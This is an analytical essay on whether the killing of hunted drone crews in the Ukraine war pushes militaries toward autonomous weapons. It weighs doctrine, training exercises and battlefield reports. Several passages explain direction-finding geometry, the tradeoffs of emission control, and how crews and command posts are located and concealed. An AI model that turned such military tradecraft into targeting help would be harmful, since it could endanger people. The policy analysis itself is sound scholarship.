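# Attacks on the Human Controllers of Weapons and the Pressure Toward Autonomy

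## How remote control exposes the operator, and why that may favour autonomy

A remotely controlled weapon is one that a person steers or fires from a distance, usually by radio. The distance protects the operator from whatever the weapon is attacking, but the radio signals that carry commands also reveal where they come from, and an enemy with suitable receivers can find the transmitter and shell it. This has become a daily problem in the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, by the researcher Oleksandra Molloy, gives an estimate for the Ukrainian side that small drones inflict roughly 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. Most of those drones have a crew on the ground behind them, and killing the crew also stops every later drone it would have flown.

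Some officials and military writers conclude that if the link gets operators killed, militaries should build weapons that need no link and let software make the decisions that operators used to make. If they are right, pressure on rules that require human control over force will grow as more crews are killed.

But an army can respond to an operator's exposure by hiding the operator, moving the operator somewhere safer, or giving the operator's decision to a machine. Only the last of these affects human control, and people often confuse the three. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield" (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones). According to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an essay on Ukraine's front line, the near-term goal is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate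 goal is full autonomy. Both would take operators off the battlefield, but only full autonomy would remove the human who picks the target, since a pilot in Lviv would still do that.

### From the crew to the strike

The typical weapon here is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot sees through the camera using goggles, and usually attacks by flying the drone into the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes pilots working close to the front with goggles and a tablet, while a navigator beside the pilot reads the terrain and reconnaissance drones stream live video.

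In the crews that the drone maker RSI Europe describes, the navigator also leads the team. He receives target data from an operations centre and turns them into directions such as "behind the building". The pilot may never see the target directly and has to trust these directions. An explosives engineer mounts and connects the charge, which is often the most dangerous job because the engineer has to leave cover to do it. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people for a single FPV strike, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

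Two radio signals connect this crew to its drone, one carrying commands out and the other carrying video back. They use separate frequencies, and engineers sort their drones by both, as a platoon commander explains in the International Legion for the Defence of Ukraine's *How FPV drones are prepared for combat missions*. The signals pass through a ground station and an antenna. Early in the war, according to RSI Europe, the antenna stood on a ten-metre mast and the operator dug in as close to it as the connecting cable required. Where the front is fluid, crews now mostly relay the signal through a second drone, whose height gives the radio a clearer path.

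The command signal and the video expose the crew in different ways. The command signal comes from the crew's own antenna, so the enemy can locate the antenna by measuring the signal's bearing from several places, a technique called direction finding. The video comes from the drone. One of Molloy's interviewees told her that anybody could watch older analogue video by tuning a portable receiver to the right frequency. Digital links that hop between frequencies have made that much harder. A drone filming its own take-off would show an eavesdropper the ground around the crew, which is presumably why Ukrainian pilots use what they call a "curtain", a program that blocks the video until the drone is up. The curtain does not stop the enemy from locating the antenna, so the Legion overstates its protection when it describes the curtain as guaranteeing the pilots' safety.

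In a section headed "The Drone Operator Is Target #1", Molloy advises keeping the ground station and antennas away from both the operator and the commander, because the equipment emits radio signals. She compares the drone operator with the radio operator of the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam.

The link can also fail even if nobody finds the crew. Jamming disrupts the signal, and hills, trees and walls block it. The drone depends on the link for flying, navigating, identifying the target and firing, a dependence Bondar and Mande call "the tether". When the link breaks, most drones crash or drift off course. A drone that dives behind a tree line or into a building at the end of its flight loses its line of sight to the antenna just when the pilot most needs the picture.

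### Which functions software can take over

"Autonomy" is a loose word for at least five jobs:

- Navigation means keeping the drone on its route without a pilot, and if need be without satellite positioning.
- Tracking means holding a marked object in view as it moves.
- Terminal guidance means steering the drone over the last stretch into a target that a human has already chosen, so that the strike succeeds even if the link dies on the way in.
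- Target selection means picking which object or person to attack.
- The decision to attack means judging whether to strike that target at all, now, with whoever else is standing near it.

Software can take on any one of these tasks without the others. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, while humans validate the targets and allocate the munitions. The system does much of the selecting, and people decide whether to attack. A drone that searches an area and dives on the first tank it recognises does both. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, distinguishes drones that carry out pre-trained tasks and cannot adapt without human help from AI that identifies and selects targets itself.

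Reports from Ukraine often blur that distinction, partly because of vocabulary. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, found that Ukraine had no legal definition of autonomy and that its military used "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". At that time, AI improved single functions such as target recognition and navigation, while humans still directed the system as a whole. A headline about "autonomous drones" may therefore refer only to terminal guidance.

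Lawyers and officers usually describe the human's role in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the weapon can carry it out. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a supervisor can veto the attack. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto an attack once the weapon is on its way. *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between "on" and "out" as one of degree, and its examples support this. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome both permit human oversight, but they work so fast that a supervisor can barely intervene.

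The labels do not line up with the definitions that states use. *Warfare* calls on-the-loop weapons semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, counts them as fully fledged autonomous weapons, because they can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that such wording also takes in decades-old radar-seeking missiles and even landmines. A United Nations expert group agreed on similar wording in 2026 for lethal systems. Britain, by contrast, long reserved the term for machines capable of "understanding higher-level intent", and could then announce that it had none. A state's promise not to build autonomous weapons therefore means little until one knows which definition it has in mind. (Here an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without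 further human action, whether or not somebody could veto it.)

Terminal guidance is hard to classify as having a human in or out of the loop. A human chooses the target, but once the link drops, nobody can call off the attack during the last few hundred metres, even if a child walks into the frame. Some human approval is even less meaningful. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, complain that "human-in-the-loop" increasingly describes a person who presses a "go" button with little insight into what the system is doing or why.

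### The argument in six steps

The argument that attacks on operators will push armies toward autonomous weapons has several steps. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, but people often present good evidence for one step as evidence for the next.

1. Human control needs a link. Engineering descriptions of real weapons test this, and the exceptions worth looking for are weapons over which a human keeps some useful control after the link has gone.
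2. The enemy can locate the link or cut it. Emission-control doctrine (the rules by which forces limit their own transmissions) and military exercises show how easily.
3. The enemy therefore attacks operators. Battlefield reports bear on this. They have to show that crews died because somebody was looking for them, since crews near a front line die of ordinary shelling too.
4. Armies respond. The test is what units actually change: where they put antennas, how far back they sit, what equipment they buy.
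5. Removing the human is the cheapest response. Fielded weapons and their prices matter here, along with earlier cases of weapons whose controllers the enemy could find. What did those armies do?
6. The rules then give way. Treaty texts, national directives and the conduct of states bear on this, and so do experiments and surveys on how much human oversight people will trade for the safety of their own troops.

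The first four steps seem sound. The argument depends most on step 5, which gets the least support. That step compares autonomy with everything else an army could do for its crews, and describing how badly the crews are suffering doesn't establish the comparison. Step 6 doesn't follow automatically either, since an army can find a weapon cheap and still refuse it. Still, it is easy to imagine how the pressure could lead to autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that commanders may come to see taking humans out of the loop as "less a choice and more a practical necessity", and act before the formal rules have changed. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human judgement about proportionate force and civilians, though she grants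 that a battlefield of fully autonomous drones does not yet exist.

In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey calls the requirement that a human approve every lethal attack "effectively dead". He argues that such approval assumes a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. He concedes that fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable and send no radio commands, keep a link that nobody can jam, and that quieter sectors still allow deliberate approval. But he maintains that a safeguard cannot depend on conditions that modern electronic warfare removes.

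Carey may well be right about that, but his three conditions fail because of jamming, speed and volume, and hardly at all because operators are being killed. The argument from jamming is also older than this war. In 2018 the journalist Kelsey Atherton reported that interference and scarce bandwidth would make direct piloting hard. Software from a Pentagon research programme had to work with 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander, enough for a low-resolution snapshot every other second, and Atherton expected pilots to become supervisors as a result. So if armies do adopt autonomous weapons, that alone will not prove that the hunting of crews drove them to it.

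### Four pressures and what each predicts

At least four pressures push toward more automation in drones. They predict different things, which gives some hope of telling them apart.

Operators who are being hunted can be expected to hide or move away. Jack Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that Russian forces systematically locate Ukrainian drone pilots and strike them with artillery, glide bombs and drones of their own. Forces News quotes analysts on the role of Rubicon, a Russian drone organisation that specialises in this. According to Watling, the purpose is to push the pilots back. A pilot farther from the front can't reach as far beyond it, so the Russians gain something even if they kill nobody. But attacks on crews give an army no direct reason to let software choose targets, provided that a person somewhere safe can still do it.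 Molloy describes Ukraine taking this approach with interceptor drones, which pilots have flown from far behind the front since early 2026.

If jamming usually cuts the signal near the target, the natural fix is terminal guidance, software that finishes an attack the pilot has already begun. It works equally well whether the pilot is in a trench or in a bunker three hundred kilometres away. More severe jamming, which cuts the link before anyone has seen a target, creates a reason for software to search for and select targets. The kind of autonomy that jamming encourages therefore depends on where the link fails, which general statements about "heavy jamming" leave out.

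An army short of people is likely to give each operator many drones. Ukrainian front-line units work at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, according to The Cipher Brief. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an outnumbered army that increasingly relies on machines to hold its front line. But drone warfare has also created new military jobs, from FPV pilots to imagery analysts, and the Australian Army Research Centre concludes that drones expand the human part of war. To save manpower, a Ukrainian unit described in *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) has a single operator run a whole raid. Someone who runs five drones against fixed targets can probably still choose each target with care. It is hard to see how they could do so with fifty drones and moving targets.

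If the need for speed drives autonomy, defensive systems should become automatic. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor works without a human approving each interception, because in a mass attack the delay could lead to more deaths than the machine's mistakes. Directive 3000.09 allows for supervised systems of this kind. It is less clear how autonomous interceptors have become. One of Molloy's interviewees, from a brigade that uses fourteen types, said that producers were all working toward full autonomy and "are not there yet". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a similar tension in military decisions generally, where direct human control cancels the speed that made the machine attractive. Even so, the argument from speed is strongest for defence against incoming drones and missiles, and it offers little support for autonomy in a drone that looks for infantry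 in a village.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, lists several of these limits: a person can control only one drone, decides at human speed, and depends on communications that an enemy may jam. It also notes that a person may refuse an unethical order, which is a different kind of limit. In practice, the pressures reinforce one another. Every crew that Russia kills worsens Ukraine's shortage of people, and a crew that pulls back has to work over a longer link, which is generally easier to jam. Attacks on operators could therefore lead indirectly to autonomy, even where their direct effect is to move the crew to a cellar in another city.

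### A worked example

The arithmetic below uses invented numbers in arbitrary units to show what step 5 depends on. Only the relations between the numbers matter.

Suppose that an army compares weapons by what it pays for each hit:

cost per hit = (drone cost + chance of losing the crew × value of the crew) ÷ success rate

Suppose a manually controlled drone costs 500, the army values a crew at 200,000, and each launch carries a 0.002 chance of losing the crew. The expected crew loss is then 200,000 × 0.002, or 400 per launch. With a success rate of 0.3, manual control costs (500 + 400) ÷ 0.3, or 3,000 per hit.

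An autonomous drone costs 600, succeeds half the time because jamming cannot stop it, and puts no crew at risk, so each hit costs 1,200. But it may also kill people whom a human pilot would have spared. If *h* is the wrongful harm that each launch adds, *as the army counts it*, the cost per hit becomes (600 + *h*) ÷ 0.5, which is below 3,000 as long as *h* is below 900.

The limit on *h* depends on the alternative. If nobody hunted the crews, manual control would cost 500 ÷ 0.3, about 1,667 per hit, and the limit would fall to about 233. If the crews are hunted but a safe remote link is available for 150 more per drone, manual control costs 650 ÷ 0.3, about 2,167 per hit, and the limit is about 483. The last two rows of the table add terminal guidance, assuming it raises the human-controlled drone's price to 600 and its success rate to 0.5.

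| What the army would use instead of autonomy | Cost per hit | Autonomy is cheaper until *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control, crews hunted | 3,000 | 900 |
| Manual control, crews not hunted | 1,667 | 233 |
| Manual control over a safe remote link | 2,167 | 483 |
| Terminal guidance, crews hunted | 2,000 | 400 |
| Terminal guidance over a safe remote link | 1,500 | 150 |

In this example, the hunting of crews accounts for most of the room for autonomy (667 out of 900), which supports the argument. But more than half of that room disappears if the army adds terminal guidance while a human still chooses the target, and five sixths disappears if it also adds a safe link. An advocate who compares full autonomy with a radio drone that has neither credits autonomy with benefits that cheaper changes would also bring.

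The result depends on its inputs, some of which change quickly. The army will buy the safe link only while it costs less than the expected loss of crew, here 400 per launch. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool of fibre-optic cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. Autonomy does not remove all risk to the crew, because somebody still has to walk out and arm the drone. If a 0.001 chance of loss remained, the first limit in the table would drop from 900 to 700.

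Speed affects the formula through the success rate. A human who must approve each shot may hit almost nothing against a fast missile, and as the success rate approaches zero, the cost per hit of manual control rises without limit, however safe the operator is. A shortage of people also raises the value of each crew.

The least settled quantity is *h*. The harm falls on the dead civilian's family, and the army that launched the drone bears it only as far as courts, commanders, allies, voters or its own conscience require. Suppose the true harm is 1,500 per launch. An army that counts all of it will keep the human pilot, but one that counts half will arrive at 750, which is under 900, and buy the autonomous drone. Law and norms affect *h*, and a rule about human control would have to work by changing it.

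The example also favours human pilots by assuming that they cause no wrongful harm themselves. Russian FPV drones have hit plainly civilian targets so often, the Institute for the Study of War notes, that people call the practice a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry found that it amounts to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Those pilots had a working link, full control of the weapon and a clear view of whom they were about to hit, which ought to have encouraged restraint.

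## What emission-control doctrine and exercises show

The second step of the argument is that an enemy can locate the control link or cut it. Armies worried about this long before first-person-view drones existed, though mostly for their headquarters, whose radios reveal their location in the same way. Army manuals explain how direction finding works, what a force can do against it and what drawbacks those measures have. Training exercises add some evidence on how units cope.

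### Finding a transmitter

A single bearing from a direction finder gives a line on the map, and the transmitter lies somewhere near it. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) calls this a line of bearing. Two lines taken from different places cross to give a general location, called a "cut", and three or more give a more precise "fix". Because every bearing is slightly wrong, three lines almost never meet at a point. They form a small triangle, and the analyst draws a circle around it and assumes the transmitter is inside. One receiver can take all the bearings if it moves between measurements.

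The errors grow with distance. A bearing that is wrong by an angle *e* misses the transmitter sideways by

miss = distance to the transmitter × tan *e*

An error of 2 degrees therefore means a miss of about 350 metres at 10 kilometres, but only 70 metres at 2 kilometres. The area the enemy has to search shrinks with the square of the distance. The table assumes two bearings that cross at right angles, each wrong by up to 2 degrees either way.

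| Distance from finder to transmitter | Sideways miss | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 700 m | 195 hectares |
| 10 km | 350 m | 49 hectares |
| 5 km | 175 m | 12 hectares |
| 2 km | 70 m | 2 hectares |

Bearings locate a transmitter most precisely when they cross at right angles. If they cross at 30 degrees, the 49-hectare square becomes a diamond with twice the area, about 2.7 kilometres from tip to tip. Armies therefore spread their direction finders out along a line. The manual's rule of thumb is that they can locate transmitters as far away as the line is long, so an 80-kilometre line can cover a depth of 80 kilometres. At that depth, bearings from the two ends cross at about 53 degrees, which is still wide enough for a good fix, but at twice the depth the angle falls to 28 degrees.

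A direction finder on a drone can get close to a transmitter and create its own line by taking bearings as it flies. By the same rule, locating a transmitter 2 kilometres away takes a line of about 2 kilometres, which a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers in two minutes. The drone may also receive signals that a hill blocks from receivers on the ground. According to the manual, terrain and antenna effects around the transmitter distort bearings more when the finder is within 15 kilometres. But at 2 kilometres, the bearing error would have to reach 10 degrees before the drone located the transmitter as inaccurately as a finder with a 2-degree error at 10 kilometres.

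Even an accurate radio fix locates only the antenna, and the crew may be somewhere else. Samuel Karoki, a sergeant writing in a professional bulletin from Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army training base, quotes a description of adversaries using mobile receivers to locate a headquarters, drones to confirm its position, and artillery to fire on it. A fix with a 350-metre error is too coarse for aiming a shell at a dugout, but it is accurate enough to direct a reconnaissance drone to the area. Placing the antenna a kilometre from the crew helps protect them against the fix, but less against the drone, which can be used to look for footpaths, vehicles and the cable to the antenna. DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission* (2026), a report on two US signal officers who had advised on support for Ukraine, mentions sensors that can spot exposed cables from space.

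### Emission control, and how badly it fits a drone pilot

The manual defines emission control as "the selective and controlled use of electromagnetic, acoustic, or other emitters". The aim is to optimise command while minimising what enemy sensors can detect. The commander picks one of five levels to suit the situation, and level 3, coded amber, is the baseline during operations. A matrix lists every emitter in the unit and its restrictions at each level, so a single order changes how everybody uses their radios. This edition replaced one from July 2019. McGovern (2025), a US Army captain, still used it as the reference in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* and found that many armoured units had not yet written their own emission-control procedures.

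Most of the protective measures are simple. Operators start at the lowest power setting and raise it only until the other station receives the signal. Directional antennas send the signal in one direction, and radar-scattering nets at the sides and back catch what leaks in other directions. Units put antennas on the slope of a hill instead of the top, so the ground blocks the signal on the enemy's side. They write messages beforehand, send them in short bursts, and use wire or a messenger instead of radio where they can. McGovern adds that a unit should vary when and where it transmits, and that civilian phone traffic near a city can hide military signals on similar frequencies.

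Frequency hopping makes a radio harder to jam, but the manual warns that units using it remain vulnerable to direction finding. In *If You Transmit, You Are Targetable*, written for American artillery soldiers, Bartlett says that "encryption is not concealment", since it hides a message's content but not its origin.

These measures suit a headquarters, which can save up its messages and stay silent between transmissions. A pilot steering an FPV drone by hand can't do this, because the drone needs commands for the whole flight. A directional antenna has to point at the drone, which is usually flying toward the enemy, so the strongest part of the beam points that way too. A hill that shields the antenna from the enemy's receivers may also block its signal to the drone. The pilot can still use wire, in the form of fibre-optic cable.

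Jamming makes this worse. The manual's remedies for a jammed radio include more transmitter power and a better-placed antenna, and it tells operators to keep transmitting so that the enemy cannot judge whether the jamming works. Each of these can make the transmitter easier to find. An enemy who both jams and hunts for transmitters therefore gains more than he would from the two separately, because jamming pushes the pilot to give up the low power and short transmissions that protected him from being found.

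All this makes a good case for automating the flying rather than the decision to attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flight lasts ten minutes and that each ten seconds of transmission carries a 1 per cent chance of the enemy locating the antenna. A pilot who steers throughout transmits for 600 seconds and has a 45 per cent chance of being found. If software flies the route and follows the target, the human might send three one-second messages, to launch, to confirm the target and to approve the attack, and the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Removing the approval message would lower it to 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the protection comes from letting software steer, and asking a person before the attack adds very little exposure.

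The example works because the drone sends the video, so the crew can watch without transmitting. The crew also needs radios that can stay silent between messages, but McGovern notes that the tracking terminals in American armoured vehicles transmit and receive continuously whenever they are switched on. If jamming blocks the video, the human has nothing to approve, even if the antenna is safe.

### What silence costs the commander

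Military doctrine treats emission control as a tradeoff between protecting the force and carrying out the mission. *Tactical EMCON Risks*, published by CRFS, which sells spectrum-monitoring equipment, reproduces a passage from the Army's main operations manual that tells leaders to limit emissions while "balancing the risks to the force with the risks to the mission". According to another manual, which Karoki quotes, survivability often comes "at the price of effectiveness". A ship that switches off its radar and radios becomes harder to find, but according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, it gives up awareness of its surroundings, channels of communication, and some safety for the aircraft flying from it.

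On land, McGovern writes, stricter levels of emission control leave leaders less able to control movement, pass on guidance, coordinate changes and receive updates. Soldiers who lose the live map of friendly positions are also more likely to fire on their own side. He concludes that strict silence suits defence, guarding an area and moving supplies, where units stay still and need few decisions. In an attack that combines tanks, infantry and artillery, he thinks working communications probably matter more than the danger from enemy electronic warfare. Matthew Tetreau, an Army major whom McGovern cites, examined a related tension in *Military Review* in late 2023. The Army wants "convergence", combining many kinds of sensor and weapon against the same enemy, which requires a robust communications network that emits constantly.

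A unit could, however, cut much of its radio traffic and lose little control. According to the U.S. Army manual, most of what American units send by radio in training is explanation rather than orders. The loss of control grows steeply only once the commander starts giving up messages that would have changed what somebody did.

A 1988 exercise showed that a division can move long distances in radio silence when the plan is fixed. The US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles, 813 of them tracked, more than 150 kilometres across Germany in 42 hours without transmitting by radio. Military police and staff teams directed traffic and resolved problems at refuelling and maintenance stops, and the division had rehearsed the move. It succeeded, as McGovern says, but the vehicles were following known routes to an assembly area. In 2019 the 2nd Marine Division tried emission control in a mock battle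 between two forces at Twentynine Palms, California. Units gained practice but also experienced the loss of control that comes with stricter levels of emission control. McGovern gives no figures for that loss.

### Mission orders and the comparison with software

Armies traditionally deal with the loss of control by relying on it less. In the doctrine that Karoki quotes, a mission order gives subordinates "the results to be attained, not how they are to achieve them". A lieutenant who knows the purpose of an attack can carry on when radio contact is lost. Bartlett calls this style of command a "survivability requirement", because leaders who demand constant updates make their own units easier to find.

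If a commander may send out a lieutenant whom nobody can reach, the same reasoning might allow sending out a drone. The comparison has some merit because in both cases the commander sets the aim and limits in advance and then loses the ability to make corrections. It also weakens one simple objection to autonomous weapons, that force is out of control as soon as the link is lost, since commanders have accepted losing contact with subordinates for as long as there have been armies.

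But the lieutenant understands what the order is for. If he arrives to find that the enemy has left and the building is full of families, he can see that the order no longer makes sense and hold his fire, even though nobody mentioned families. He also answers for what he does. The U.S. Army manual's preface requires commanders, staffs and subordinates to make sure that their decisions comply with the law. A mission order therefore passes a decision to someone with a duty that software doesn't have.

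Trust is a less decisive difference. Commanders trust subordinates they have trained with, and engineers can test software far more often than anyone can test a lieutenant. But any weakness the tests miss will be in every copy. Lieutenants misjudge things in different ways, whereas a hundred drones with the same software may all mistake the same tractor for a gun.

The comparison also mixes up two links. A mission order cuts the traffic between a headquarters and its drone crew, but not the traffic between the crew and its drone, which is what gives away the pilot's position. If anything, mission orders favour human control, since they move the decision to attack down to a more junior human, who can make it without first radioing for permission.

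I think the difference matters less for some weapons than for others. When someone can write down the whole purpose of an order beforehand, such as attacking any radar that transmits from a given stretch of sea in the next half hour, software has little to interpret and the comparison is fairly good. It is poor for a drone that looks for soldiers in a village, because nobody will have thought to write down the things that should stop that attack.

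### What the training centres found

The best-described recent findings come from the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, where visiting American brigades fight a resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, with simulated gunfire but real jamming. Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) draws on interviews with current and former members of that force. The regiment's equipment ranges from backpack jammers to copies of high-powered Russian systems.

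One of the opposing force's favourite tricks is to find the frequency visitors are using to control a drone and tune in to its feed. Inexperienced operators leave their own GPS coordinates visible on the display, and the opposing force uses them to launch a simulated precision strike.

This is good evidence that careless use of a link can expose operators, but it did not involve direction finding. The operators' own feed showed their coordinates. Encrypting the feed or removing the coordinates from the display would prevent this kind of exposure, and neither requires a drone that chooses its own targets.

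The opposing force's jamming could not completely shut down the visitors' communications. American units plan four layers of communication (primary, alternative, contingency and emergency), and when one failed they fell back on another, sometimes noisy voice radio or low-bandwidth text. But commanders used to a live digital map struggled to follow the battle and made decisions more slowly. Their subunits moved without coordination, so the opposing force could defeat them one at a time.

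That result bears on Michael Carey's claim that modern electronic warfare has ended human approval of each attack. A slow text channel is useless for steering a drone, but it can still carry a "yes" or "no" if the person answering has already seen the target. But these were mostly links between headquarters and units, and a small drone flying low over the enemy has a much weaker connection and no room for four backups.

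The regiment's own remedy was to rely on its junior leaders, who, according to its commander, Colonel Kevin Black, switch between channels on their own authority and keep fighting when the technology fails. They are also unusually well practiced. The head of the regiment's information-warfare staff had fought eight to ten mock battles a year there for seven years, or some sixty in all. According to the article, the Army could not give every brigade such experience. The regiment also has more jammers and drones than a typical brigade, so an ordinary opponent might cause the visitors less trouble.

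Elsewhere, units have mostly learned to hide. C4ISRNet's *How to turn drones’ detection ability against them — cheaply* (2024) showed troops at the Joint Readiness Training Center improvising cheap decoys to distract drones hunting for signals. At Hohenfels in Germany, Karoki watched a NATO aviation unit run telephone lines between its command posts and bury the exhaust hoses of its generators. The unit also banned phones with SIM cards from outside central Europe, which would have stood out among the local ones. Other units moved their headquarters into trucks parked in thick woods, where the trees hid them and weakened their radio signals.

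Another article, from Breaking Defense (2026), describes newer ways to hide signals: low-power radios that relay messages through a mesh of nearby radios, satellite links such as Starlink, and military traffic disguised inside commercial networks. These methods spread the signal out or hide it among others, so that the enemy finds no single transmitter worth attacking with a missile.

### Command posts in Ukraine

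The Center for Army Lessons Learned (2024), which collects combat experience for the US Army, published advice from a manual by Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces on how battalion command posts can survive. According to the manual, high-power, long-range radios quickly draw missile and artillery fire, and the enemy often targets the area less than 15 minutes after a transmission.

The figure comes from practitioners' advice, not a count of strikes, and applies to powerful radios. But it agrees with what the signal officers told DefenseScoop in 2026, that the enemy can detect and target almost any emission within minutes. It is also better evidence than the timeline in Bartlett's article, a made-up teaching case in which an enemy detects a headquarters at 02:21 and has drones and shells on the way by 02:28. If the Ukrainian figure is roughly right, some American headquarters take too long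 to move, because taking down a command post could still take 30 minutes in a recent test of the Army's new command network.

Ukrainian advice is to hide the command post in a basement, which masks emissions and protects against shelling, and to place the antennas some distance away. Staff should ban mobile phones and handheld radios and keep Wi-Fi routers at or below ground level. Repeaters can carry the signal where the terrain blocks it. Since Russian drones search for the white dish of a Starlink terminal, soldiers make decoys from pot lids covered in white paint or a tablecloth, and add cables, cigarette butts and trousers on a washing line to make the place look lived in.

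Despite the danger, these command posts usually sat only 2 to 5 kilometres from the front, because battalions had to talk to their companies and radio quality falls with distance. The army was under constant observation, so it put its effort into concealing the posts rather than moving them back. This shows how much danger an army will accept to keep control. However, the advice comes from a period before February 2024 when fewer drones were searching for targets behind the lines, and a battalion commander is much harder to replace with software than a pilot is.

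The sources give conflicting guidance on high-frequency (HF) radio. McGovern favours the frequencies that the enemy is worst at finding or jamming, and notes that most Russian systems target the higher bands, which is a reason to use HF, a comparatively low band. The Ukrainian manual tells command posts to avoid HF because its emissions are strong and easy to recognise. McGovern also notes that HF signals travel farther, so the enemy can detect them from farther away. The right choice probably depends on which receivers the enemy has nearby at the time.

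Radio emissions are only one of the things that can reveal people's positions. Ukrainian soldiers had local firms make thermal covers for Starlink terminals because the terminals' heat exposed their positions. The Cove's *If you emit, you die*, an Australian Army paper, argues that controlling radio emissions alone will not hide a command post. The same must be true for drone crews, including those who only arm and launch an autonomous drone, since an overhead camera can find them even if they transmit nothing.

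### Where exercises stop being informative

The strikes in an exercise are simulated, so nobody learns how a crew flies after losing a nearby crew, or how much risk to civilians its commander would then accept. Peacetime rules also restrict jamming. *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* (Tucker) reports that American special-warfare trainers are asking regulators for larger areas where they can jam phone and GPS signals. Until they get them, troops will train against weaker jamming than forces face in Ukraine.

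Some training exercises can't show how fast a real enemy would find a transmitter, because the instructors decide how long a unit can transmit before it counts as found. Bartlett, for example, wants instructors to declare a unit "detected" once it has transmitted for too long, and to remove it from the fight if it continues. This is probably an excellent way to teach units to keep transmissions short.

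Numbers are also scarce. The accounts from the training centres describe what usually happens but give few counts of how often. The National Training Center has sensors that can map a unit's emissions, and in 2025 McGovern was still urging the Army to collect such data and compare how well different procedures work and how much they reduce control.

None of these exercises compared human-approved weapons with autonomous ones either, and step 5 requires that comparison. A trial could provide it by having the same crews work twice under the same emission limits and jamming, once with drones that fly themselves but need human approval to attack, and once with drones that attack without approval. Umpires would count the crews located, the targets hit and the wrong targets hit. If few extra crews were lost and few extra targets missed when the drones needed approval, the case for removing the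 human would have to rest on something other than the crews' safety.

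## Battlefield reports of attacks on drone crews

Drone crews have suffered real losses in Ukraine, but no independent party counts them, and nearly every figure comes from one of the two armies. The reports show convincingly that each side sets out to find and kill the other's drone crews, but they are poor evidence of how often it succeeds.

Drone crews are targets because pilots are harder to replace than drones, as a Ukrainian operator explains in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025). Ukraine has especially few people to spare. Robert Brovdi, commander of its separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, warned against counting on many new volunteers in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's drone commander says three eliminated Russian battalions a day is not enough*.

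### Rubicon

Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, founded the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies on 2 August 2024. Until then, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), leading Russian drone groups had relied on volunteers for money, and their lessons had spread unevenly through the army. Rubicon brought research, purchasing, training and combat units into one organisation. It could take drone crews from ordinary units, and its members earn about as much as special forces. Manufacturers supply it and get its feedback directly, which speeds up changes to the drones.

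FPRI counts about 1,450 people in Rubicon at the end of March 2025 and about 5,000 in the spring of 2026. About 1,150 of the 5,000 work in the headquarters, research, training and support. The rest serve in combat units, mostly detachments, whose standard size rose from 149 posts to 474. A 474-post detachment has 46 teams that fly FPV drones and 16 that fly reconnaissance aircraft. It also has 29 people who work against enemy drones, including two radar teams, two jamming teams and two teams that listen for radio signals.

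FPRI does not give a source for this staffing table. If it is roughly right, one detachment can detect a drone crew's transmissions, watch its position from the air and attack it without help from another unit. That combination is probably deliberate, and FPRI lists enemy drone teams and supplies as the detachments' typical targets.

Rubicon first made a difference in Russia's Kursk region, where it helped to push out Ukrainian forces that had crossed the border in 2024. *Russia's drone revolution heaps pressure on Ukrainian defenses*, a CNN report by Lister and Gak from November 2025, cites two Ukrainian commanders who fought there. They noticed a well-trained unit suddenly hunting their supplies and drone operators and only later learned its name, which makes them better witnesses than soldiers who already knew Rubicon's reputation. But the unit was also attacking roads, and Euromaidan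 Press' *Leader of Russia's most elite drone unit identified* (2025) mentions that North Korean troops fought alongside the Russians, so nobody can say how much killing operators contributed to the Ukrainian withdrawal.

In April 2025 most of the Kursk force moved to the Donetsk region in eastern Ukraine. A battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade, which faced Rubicon near Kostiantynivka, told CNN that his battalion lost most of its antennas, radios, vehicles and drone launch sites in a single week. According to FPRI, other brigades in the area similarly reported that they could not hold their infantry and drone positions once they could no longer supply them. Drone crews have to stop flying when they receive no batteries, even if the enemy never finds them.

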